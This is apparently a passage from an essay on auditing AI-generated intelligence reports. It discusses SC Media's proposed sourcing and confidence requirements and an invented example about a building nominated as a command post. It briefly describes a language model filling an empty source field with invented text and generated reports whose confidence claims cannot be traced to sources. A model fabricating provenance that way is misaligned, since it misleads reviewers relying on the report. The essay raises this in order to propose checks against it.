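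In 2026, the cybersecurity trade publication SC Media described this problem in generated intelligence reports. Such a report may name a threat actor, use the phrase "we assess with moderate confidence", and end with a list of sources. It reads like finished intelligence, but a reader cannot tell which sentence depends on which source, why the confidence is moderate, or whether anyone considered another explanation. A reviewer could ask a human analyst these questions, but there may be nobody to ask about a generated report.

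SC Media proposes three minimum requirements: a source for each claim instead of a bibliography, a stated basis for the confidence level, and a mark that separates what the software retrieved from what it inferred. It leaves out a list of rejected alternatives because a reader cannot check whether they were the right ones. That reason is too strong for the building, because a reviewer can test the idea that families live there by asking for footage of the entrance, even if he cannot know what other explanations the analyst missed.

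The completed record depends on keeping source handling separate from judgment. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* welcomes a process that combines them into a single operation. This could save analysts a great deal of time, but a judgment about the building could then raise the grade of the report that supports it without anyone noticing.

The best way to prevent records that look complete but contain no real information is to let fields stay blank. A program should copy descriptors that collectors wrote, mark any text it generated, and leave a field visibly blank when it has nothing to copy. Having a language model fill that field with "source has established access" does more damage than leaving it blank. The command could also check a randomly chosen claim in each record against the item cited for it, which takes about a minute, and return the record if the two don't match.

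A generated summary of the invented nomination might read, "We assess with moderate confidence, based on human, intercept and drone reporting, that the building is a command post." All three kinds of reporting exist, so the sentence would pass a quick inspection. If an item number followed each claim, the reviewer would find that only the human report concerns a command post, and he could open that report and trace it to the shopkeeper.
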